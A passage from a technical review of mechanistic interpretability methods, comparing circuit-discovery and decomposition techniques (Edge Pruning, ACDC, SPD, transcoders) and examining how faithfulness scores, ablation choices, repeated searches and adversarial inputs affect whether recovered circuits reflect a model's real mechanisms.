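Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, their method for training a mask over edges, on two compiled models. One has two layers and computes the fraction of "x" tokens, and the other has three layers and reverses a list. With zero ablation, the method recovered both circuits perfectly.

This rules out gross errors in the method but gives little evidence about whether the method needs an adversary. In a compiled model, the edges outside the circuit carry nothing that later parts use. An adversary that switched them back on would do no damage, so a mask trained with the whole complement ablated would have no omissions that only an adversary could reveal.

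The benchmark by Gupta and colleagues is harder. They compared five methods on the 16 main models by how well each separated the edges of the known circuit from all other edges. Two of the methods train masks, one over nodes and one over edges. The others are ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and two versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. One version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several intermediate points and is usually more accurate than the other.

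ACDC clearly beat the node mask, with a randomly drawn ACDC score exceeding a randomly drawn node-mask score about 74% of the time. It beat the edge mask only 54% of the time by the same measure, though the difference was still statistically significant. The edge mask and EAP-IG were indistinguishable. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that researchers had traced by hand and that might be wrong, had found ACDC and node masks about equally good.

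### How well parameter decomposition recovers the mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD, the forerunner of VPD that uses random ablations and no adversary, on several toy models. The simplest compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature uses one column of W, and the other columns hardly matter while their features are inactive. The five columns are therefore the mechanisms that a decomposition should find. SPD started with 20 subcomponents, of which five matched the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

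A second model compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions, and two more are these same networks with an identity matrix inserted in the middle. In all four, the average cosine similarity between the columns of W and the best-matching subcomponents was 1.000, and the average ratio of their lengths was between 0.992 and 1.031. APD, the earliest method in the series, produced components about 10% too short in the two models without the identity matrix.

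The identity matrix tests whether a method splits one mechanism into many. It passes on every feature in the same way, so the smaller network needs only two rank-one pieces for its two dimensions, however many features there are. SPD found exactly two pieces, while APD did not recover the mechanisms in these models.

A more difficult network has 50 neurons and learns to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs, so it has to spread each computation over several neurons. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, as Bushnaq and colleagues expected. They had been unsure what to expect for the matrix that carries the results out of the neurons. APD had divided that matrix into about 100 mechanisms, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and seemed to form a single mechanism.

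Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD went wrong because of a poorly chosen setting. They point out that SPD's components match the network's computations more closely. But this part of the result isn't a recovery test, because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

The result also depends on how heavily training penalises causal importance. If the penalty is too low, several subcomponents respond to the same input. If it is too high, the output matrix also splits into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as it did with APD. Researchers can use the known right answer for the first matrix to help recognise a good setting, but they have no such answer for a language model.

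### A transcoder that skips a step

A method can also reproduce a known network perfectly and still get its mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this without using masks. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block, but a feature in a cross-layer transcoder that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers.

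The test network has two layers with hand-set weights. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

Four neurons in the first layer detect whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. A single neuron in the second layer adds their outputs and becomes active only if both pairs differ. If this second-layer neuron is removed, the model can't compute the answer.

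With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a sum of single steps, in effect a lookup table. Separate transcoders trained for each layer did recover the second step.

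The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty. If one feature writes to two layers with vectors of length 1, a penalty on their combined length is √2, or about 1.41. Using two separate features would bring the penalty to 2. The loss favors accurate outputs and few active features, but it has no term that preserves the intermediate step.

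The network has only 16 inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to learn. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest very different mechanisms for the same behaviour, and we can't check which is right because the true mechanism is unknown.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a researcher's score ranks a worse circuit above a faithful one, using 14 tasks. Ten use models from the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues. The other four are IOI, choosing a year later than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of an acronym. These four use pretrained language models in which earlier researchers had traced the circuit for each task.

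Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score, F, is the negative KL divergence from the intact model's predictions on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Held-out behaviour, Q, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q instead counts the answers that name a later year. They measured Q only with resampling ablation, but calculated F separately with resampling, mean and zero ablation.

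They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. If B is the circuit with better held-out behaviour and W the one with worse, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The first experiment tested the score on edited circuits, without a search algorithm. Geng and colleagues took the existing circuit for each task and replaced some of its components with an equal number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single component to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions of each size. This table shows how often the score misranked two edited circuits. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

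| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the score ranked the circuits slightly worse than chance. Most misrankings under resampling were much less serious. Across these four tasks, half of them led to a loss of no more than one percentage point, although 333 of 2,879 led to a loss of at least five.

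When F and Q use different ablations, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. The benchmark models help because their intended circuits are known. In one of them, which swaps neighbouring elements of a list, the intended circuit matched 99.9% of the intact model's answers. But when Geng and colleagues compared it with edited versions under zero ablation, the score misranked 71.7% of the pairs, with an average loss of 61 points. A loss this large is possible only if the score usually ranked a damaged circuit above the intended one.

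Even this result needs some caution, because Gupta and colleagues had trained these networks to tolerate resampling but not zero ablation, which put zero ablation at a disadvantage. Under resampling, the score misranked only 1.1% of the same comparisons.

### Circuits from actual searches

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. Edge-SP is the one that trains a mask over edges. The results for the four language-model tasks follow, again with the average loss in Q in brackets.

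| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The misranking rates under resampling range from 13.2% to 24.4%, higher than for the edited circuits. One likely reason is that a search returns circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank than circuits with very different amounts of damage. The losses are correspondingly small. IOI has 100 prompts with three resampled versions of each, so an average loss of one or two percentage points is about three to six answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings are probably noise.

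On the benchmark models, the misranking rate for trained masks under resampling was 16.2%, but the average loss was only 0.12 points. A wrongly chosen circuit would therefore be hard to detect from its behaviour.

Changing the scoring formula didn't solve the problem. On the language-model tasks under resampling, the difference in raw scores between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% of pairs, and the difference in probabilities misranked 17.6%. Across all three ablation methods, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. In 144 of these, the loss was at least five points.

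The hand-traced circuits are also an imperfect standard. The Docstring circuit matched only 34% of the intact model's answers, while the trained masks of the same size averaged 37%. Geng and colleagues therefore use Q to judge which circuit is better, rather than assuming the published one is.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablation leaves the components inside the circuit in place but changes the inputs they receive from outside it. A head that works well in the intact model may fail when it receives activations from another prompt, while a head in a worse circuit may happen to work well with them. The score therefore partly measures how robust a circuit is to ablation.

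To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the searches. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in Q, and the score had to rank the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They recorded the intact model's signals on each prompt and fed some back in along connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections. A selection succeeded if it reversed the ranking on the validation prompts and then again on the held-out prompts.

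They found a successful selection for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that the score had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Each group contains the excluded inputs to one component. The first successful selection at this level typically covered one group with 17 connections.

The replacement values therefore influence which circuit scores higher. But the search looked only for reversals in one direction and had up to 50 chances to find one. The held-out prompts guard against selections that work only for particular sentences, but a selection could still reverse a close ranking without correcting anything fundamental. The figure of 96 is hard to judge without knowing how often the same search can reverse a ranking that was already correct.

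Context distortion also explains less under resampling, because F and Q both come from circuits with resampled inputs and so share the same kind of distortion. They still use different prompts, and F depends on the whole distribution of predictions, while Q depends only on the chosen answer. A small change in probability can change that answer, while a larger one may not.

The main limit of the study is that Q also comes from an ablated network, so it doesn't measure the intact model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. They show that the score can rank the circuit with worse behaviour higher, which is a good reason to distrust the score, but the circuit with better behaviour may also be mechanistically wrong.

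### Would an adversary correct the ranking?

Geng and colleagues used only resampling, mean and zero ablation, always on the whole complement, and did not test an adversarial objective. Their restoration experiment nevertheless resembles one, because it leaves part of the complement on. (The match isn't exact, since they inserted recorded signals, whereas a component that an adversary leaves on recomputes its output from altered inputs.)

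An adversarial score is the worst result over all permitted ablations. Ablating the whole complement is one of these, so a circuit's adversarial score can never be better than its ordinary one. An adversary can therefore correct a misranking only by lowering the worse circuit's score further than the better circuit's. Consider two invented cases, in which lower KL divergences are better:

| Case | Circuit | Whole complement ablated | Part of it restored | Worst of the two |
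|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better (B) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Worse (W) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Better (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Worse (W) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ordinary score ranks W above B in both cases, and restoring part of the complement reverses both rankings. In case 1, the restoration helps B, which depends on signals that the ablation had disrupted. Restoring them does not help the adversary, so it ablates everything and W still ranks higher. In case 2, the restoration hurts W, which had worked only because the ablation removed something that interferes with it. The adversary restores that part, so B ranks higher.

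An adversarial objective should therefore correct misrankings in which the worse circuit is an artefact of the ablation, but not those in which the ablation lowers the better circuit's score. The reversed rankings in the 96 cases could have either cause, and comparing each circuit's score before and after the restoration would show which.

A mask can also grow during training. If circuit B fails without certain outside signals, the optimizer can add the components that supply them. Geng and colleagues held size constant, so their comparisons exclude this. Adding them would make the circuit more complete, but it could also fill the circuit with components that only keep activations in their usual range, as in the bracket circuit of Bushnaq and colleagues.

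The benchmark models would be good for testing adversarial objectives, because these objectives should rank the intended circuit above edited versions of the same size. But someone would first have to check that the intended circuit withstands the adversary. In one of the main models, accuracy fell to 64% when Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the intended circuit with its average, and an adversary could lower it at least as far. A fairer test might need new models, trained with a strictness loss in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to swap.

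## Repeated searches and inputs chosen to break a circuit

Geng and colleagues could compare circuits from the same search method only because repeated searches returned different ones. If a network uses a single mechanism for a task, repeated searches should find mostly the same components, and a circuit that describes the mechanism should work on every prompt for the task. Researchers have tested both predictions on well-known circuits, and both often fail.

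In very small networks, several circuits can fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions. Several circuits made no errors, and the number of such circuits grew quickly with network size. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so researchers have to repeat the search and compare the results.

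### A penalty for reusing edges

Chen and colleagues designed a search that deliberately looks for a different circuit each time. They started from DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, which gives each edge e a trainable score l_e and sets all omitted edges to zero. Once a search has returned a set of edges R, the next search minimizes

L = L_faith + λ_s L_sparse + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R),

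L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R.

Here E is the set of all edges, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e. The first three terms come from DiscoGP, and the last penalizes edges that an earlier circuit used.

On IOI in GPT-2, this produced the two circuits mentioned earlier, which have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both reach 100% accuracy. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, two IOI searches from different starting values overlapped by 18.5%, so ordinary repetition makes the result look more stable than it is.

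Overlap also depends on what the researcher counts. The two IOI circuits share 64% of the nodes that appear in either, but each contains about 70% of all nodes, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that circuits for different tasks look alike. In Gemma-2 models, one method's circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 62% to 100% when compared by whole components, but by at most 12% when compared by neurons.

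### Eleven shared edges, then three

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 penalized searches on IOI. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But the circuits overlap far more than random selections would. Together they use 7,382 different edges, whereas 20 random selections of this size would use about 14,300 and would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20.

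The 11 shared edges also seem to account for much of the performance, since the model answers more than 90% of the prompts correctly with everything else set to zero. Two circuits can therefore have the most important edges in common even if they share few edges overall.

Among these 11, Chen and colleagues found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. They form a path from the embedded text through the first MLP block, then through the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), to the output. Removing them from the penalized circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When DiscoGP could not use any of the three, it found no circuit for the whole task with more than 80% accuracy.

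Even so, Chen and colleagues argue that no single component is essential. Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When they split the prompts by word order and searched each half separately, they also found accurate circuits that lack these edges.

However, the split makes the task easier. In one half, the right answer is always the first name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other half, it is always the second. A circuit for either half can rely on position alone without detecting which name is repeated, so its success doesn't show that the three edges are unnecessary for the full task.

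The three-edge circuit probably works because of zero ablation. Wang and colleagues identified head 7 in layer 10 as one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score. In the intact model, this head attends mainly to the correct name. In the three-edge circuit, it receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it should attend evenly to all tokens. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, the name that occurs twice loses more than the name that occurs once, and the correct name ends up with the higher score.

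### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues explain their results with what they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a language model spreads each task over a dense set of partly redundant computations, which is why many sparse circuits can produce the same answers.

Their supporting proof assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges. If E is now the number of edges, there are "E choose s" circuits with s edges. After rounding every score to a multiple of δ, the number of distinguishable results is at most about

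K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D,

where B is the largest effect of any edge and D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must agree to within δ on every prompt. If there are many more, some such pair must also have a low overlap.

But two circuits that agree with each other can both be wrong. To conclude that they give the model's answers, the proof must also assume that pruning barely changes the scores. The counting condition is also hard to meet for a realistic set of prompts. GPT-2 small has about 10^1,937 possible circuits with 1,000 edges. If each of the two names' scores can take 100 values, the possible results outnumber these circuits once there are 485 prompts. The proof then doesn't guarantee that two circuits will agree, though some still may. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem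 that circuits aren't unique.

### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, shares an author with Chen and colleagues' work but interprets such differences another way. It tests whether circuits found on different inputs also compute different things.

The task is to copy a word. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture. They ran ACDC on three samples from each condition in five Pythia language models, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows their average overlap and accuracy.

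| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Most of the variation between circuits has little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 38.5% of their edges, barely more than circuits from different bands. Yet the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own.

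The averages obscure a larger difference in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

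Three further results suggest a shared mechanism. For every model above 70M parameters, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions are enough to recover nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. The edges unique to one condition recover none of it on their own, and 87% to 93% of them appear in only one of the three searches.

The researchers also swapped activations between bands in the intact models. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band. But in two of these models the swap worked best in the last layer, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that both bands represent the answer in the same way, but it is weaker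 evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way for both.

Finally, a control showed that the method can detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or look up an answer memorized in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and those for different rules by 21%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

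The transfer tests still can't distinguish rules that agree on every prompt of this form. In the replication of Gao and colleagues' work, many circuits followed the wrong pronoun rule, and only a new kind of prompt revealed it.

### Which connections the test leaves on

The comparison also depends on how the researcher runs a circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 50 later parts of the network and the circuit includes only one of those edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and replaces the other 49. A source-level test keeps all 50, because the head belongs to the circuit.

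In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions reached only 12% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B under the edge-level test. Their accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the source-level test. In Pythia-70M, the difference between the two tests was 22 points.

The edge-level test shows that this strict common core needs additional edges to perform the task, and the transfer results show that different searches can supply different ones. A researcher using the source-level test would instead conclude that the core performs the task and that the remaining edges hardly matter. A source-level score can be valid for a set of heads, but it doesn't support a claim about the particular connections between them.

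### Real alternatives or artefacts

Chen and colleagues treat circuits with different edges as different mechanisms, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also requires evidence that they compute differently. The second study shows that circuits can differ in most of their edges without such evidence. But its circuits shared more than a third of their edges on average and were found without a penalty on overlap, so the study doesn't settle whether the two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap are one mechanism or two.

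They may be real alternatives. Chen and colleagues say that such circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. But they may also be artefacts of zero ablation and of an objective that accepts any set of edges sufficient for the right answer. Chen and colleagues' own comparisons on IOI show that both choices matter. They repeated Edge Pruning with different random seeds and ACDC with the attention heads in different orders:

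| Method | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Share in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, resampling | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |

A circuit trained with the KL divergence has to match all the model's predictions, and fewer sets of edges can do that. Chen and colleagues suggest that this only makes the search look stable, because the circuit keeps edges unrelated to the task. That may be part of the reason, but the extra edges may also include some that influence the choice between the names and that a task loss leaves out.

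The complement scores cast further doubt on the claim that the two circuits are independent. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. Either the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it fails when much of the remaining network is switched on.

Removing edges from the intact model could separate these explanations. A researcher would first remove only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit, leaving the 96 shared edges in place. If the second circuit is a working alternative, the model should still answer correctly. The researcher would then remove the edges unique to the second circuit instead, and finally both sets. If the circuits are real alternatives, removing both sets should do much more harm than removing either one alone, and more than removing equally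 many comparable edges from outside both circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise concludes that only targeted ablation of several circuits would show that a model contains independent pathways.

Another test would run the penalized search on the models in the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, which were trained to follow one chosen circuit. If the search also finds accurate circuits with little overlap in those models, such circuits are poor evidence of separate mechanisms. A third test would compare the activity of shared heads in both circuits and in the intact model. If a head carries different information in the two circuits, the circuits may work differently, but at most one of them can match what that head does in the intact model.

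The low-overlap circuits have not been tested with adversarial ablation. Chen and colleagues tested them by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also used fixed kinds of ablation. An adversary attacking the second IOI circuit could choose the removal described above, since it leaves that circuit intact and switches on most of the rest of the model. As with VPD's decomposition, failure alone wouldn't prove that a circuit is an artefact, so attacking both circuits and the hand-traced one with the same settings would be more informative.

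### Searching for the inputs where a circuit fails

Repeated searches vary the circuit, but a researcher can also hold the circuit fixed and look for prompts on which it behaves differently from the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is weak evidence that two algorithms are similar, because very different functions can give the same output for one input. Average agreement over many inputs is better evidence, but it can still hide a small group of serious failures.

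In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in the hand-traced circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts x with 1,000 corrupted prompts x̃. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs, with the complement's activations taken from x̃, and calculated

D_KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃) ),

where M is the intact model's prediction and C is the circuit's. They then examined the highest values instead of just the average.

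The corrupted prompts in earlier work closely matched the originals. In IOI, for example, only the names changed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed the place and the object to change, because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't involve either. The table gives the KL divergences for both versions.

| Task | Pairing | Average | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
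| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model correctly predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". With matched prompts, the circuit's worst errors often repeated the giver's name. The Greater-Than circuit was much more robust. Even in its ten worst cases with free pairing, its top prediction was the same as the model's.

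Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Grouping all the prompts by object supported this, although the circuit also did badly on prompts with some other objects. In each of the ten worst pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so the omitted components may also carry information about gender.

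The search relies on random sampling, so the highest value is only a lower bound on the worst case. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues cover every input in a range, but only a very small range. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso offer a weaker guarantee about percentiles. With n independent samples, the probability that the sample's (p + ε) percentile is at least as high as the true p percentile is

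F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For instance, 1,282 samples are enough for the sample's 96th percentile to exceed the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't cover the rarest failures, and the million pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them.

### Prompts that the model itself gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, later found another demanding set of inputs without using an adversary. They tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. These errors hardly affect an average, so a circuit can leave out whatever causes them and still score well.

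With mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit and three circuits from automated searches gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two possible names, the circuits corrected most of the model's mistakes. Edge Pruning's circuit reproduced the fewest mistakes (11.4%), even though its training used the KL divergence and so also rewarded matching them.

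This may be partly because errors tend to occur when the two names have similar scores, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had equally close scores. This reduced the gap in several other tasks, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

They also found some of the missing components. They made 63 additions to the hand-traced circuit, each an attention head at a particular token position. On new prompts, these additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Raising the score of the repeated name instead, by an amount that lost about as many correct answers, reproduced only 20.4%.

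The object also mattered here. The added components reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit missed. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", and this restored the correct name in 107 of those cases. The experiment was run inside the enlarged circuit, but it supports the earlier suspicion that the published IOI circuit leaves out a way the object influences the choice of name.

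A circuit may fail on new inputs because it was already unfaithful on the inputs used to find it, rather than because the model has switched to another mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on several variants of each task. Of 59 circuits found with one gradient-based method, 17 had a faithfulness score below 0.3 even on the variant used to find them. Researchers need this baseline to interpret a low score on another variant.

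### Adversarial inputs and adversarial ablations

An adversary over inputs searches for the prompt with the largest divergence under a fixed ablation method, while VPD's adversary searches for the most damaging ablation on fixed prompts, so each can miss failures that the other finds.

If two omitted heads cancel each other on every prompt, an adversarial search over inputs won't detect them, but a search over ablations can by removing only one.

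Suppose an IOI circuit omits a head that is active only when someone gives a kiss. If the batch contains no such prompt, no ablation of this head does any damage. Even if one prompt in 100 is of this kind and ablating the head on that prompt causes a divergence of 5, the batch average rises by only 0.05. An adversary that searches over inputs can find that prompt directly. Neither adversary detects a redundant circuit that the researcher has left out.

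The method of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso varies the ablation somewhat, since each corrupted prompt supplies different replacement activations. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" although the word wasn't in the original prompt, so the damage in these cases came mainly from the replacement activations. But each run still replaced the circuit's whole complement, so the search couldn't expose heads that always cancel out.

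An adversary that chose both the prompt and a separate ablation for it would cover more failures, but it could also exploit noise. VPD limits this by sharing ablations across a batch. One compromise is to collect difficult prompts first, then search for a single ablation pattern that does damage across all of them.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed using difficult inputs when searching for circuits as well. Zhang and colleagues later tried a version of this with ACDC on IOI, giving the model's errors half the total weight in the loss. The resulting circuits reproduced 37.0% of the model's errors instead of 9.3%, but their agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

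## Interventions on the intact model, with matched controls

The searches described so far choose components by measuring the effects of ablation. A quicker way is to choose components whose activity predicts a behaviour, such as neurons that are more active when a model is about to give a wrong answer. Some of these may be correlates, which track the behaviour without helping to produce it. Researchers test for this by changing the chosen components while the rest of the model runs normally.

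Intervening on the intact model avoids a weakness of testing a circuit in isolation, because most of the network stays in place. But a single experiment can mislead in either direction. Removing components may damage the model so broadly that any behaviour suffers, or other components may compensate for the loss of a real cause.

### What a loss of 20 points means

Suppose someone selects 20 attention heads whose activity predicts correct answers, and removing them lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. For comparison, they also remove 100 random sets of 20 heads from the same layers. Here are two invented results:

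| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from random sets | 3 points | 18 points |
| Standard deviation of these losses | 2 points | 5 points |
| Extra loss from the selected heads | 17 points | 2 points |
| Random sets that cost 20 points or more | 0 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Rank p-value | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The rank p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected set.

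In case 1, it clearly matters which heads the researcher removes. In case 2, removing almost any 20 heads from these layers does similar harm, so the loss is not evidence for this selection. The result doesn't show that the selected heads are uninvolved either, because the random sets may contain other heads that the task needs. A researcher who drew only one random set in case 2 might have got a loss of 10 points and wrongly concluded that the selected heads were special.

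Even case 1 leaves room for general damage. If the selected heads also cost 20 points on an unrelated task, they probably do something that the model needs for most tasks. Other controls catch other errors:

| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | Removing that many components does this much damage, whichever they are |
| Random sets from the same layers | The damage depends on where the components are, for example in early layers that feed everything later |
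| Random sets with similar activity | Very active components do more damage, whatever they compute |
| A second task | The components matter for most things the model does |
| Data not used for the selection | The components looked important by luck |
| Repeating the selection | The method chose arbitrarily among similar components |
| Several strengths of intervention | The result holds only for an extreme change |

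### Five heads that seem to copy words

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 sequences, then remeasured the five largest effects on 100 new sequences. New sequences are needed because the largest of 144 noisy measurements are likely to be inflated by chance.

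On the new sequences, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to losing about a third of its probability. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, so the same-layer comparison was needed, but location explains little of the effect.

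Huang then tested whether the heads matter specifically for copying, using simple addition as a comparison task. Removing them worsened copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, which itself worsened by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least this large fairly often (p = 0.078). In a larger repetition, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The five heads evidently matter, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to copying. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so a task it can do would have been a better comparison.

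The study also found a programming error that all of these controls could miss. An existing program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together, so it never removed an individual head. Its estimates were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

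A language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that neither the facts nor its context supports. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of neurons predicts and influences hallucinations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this claim in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

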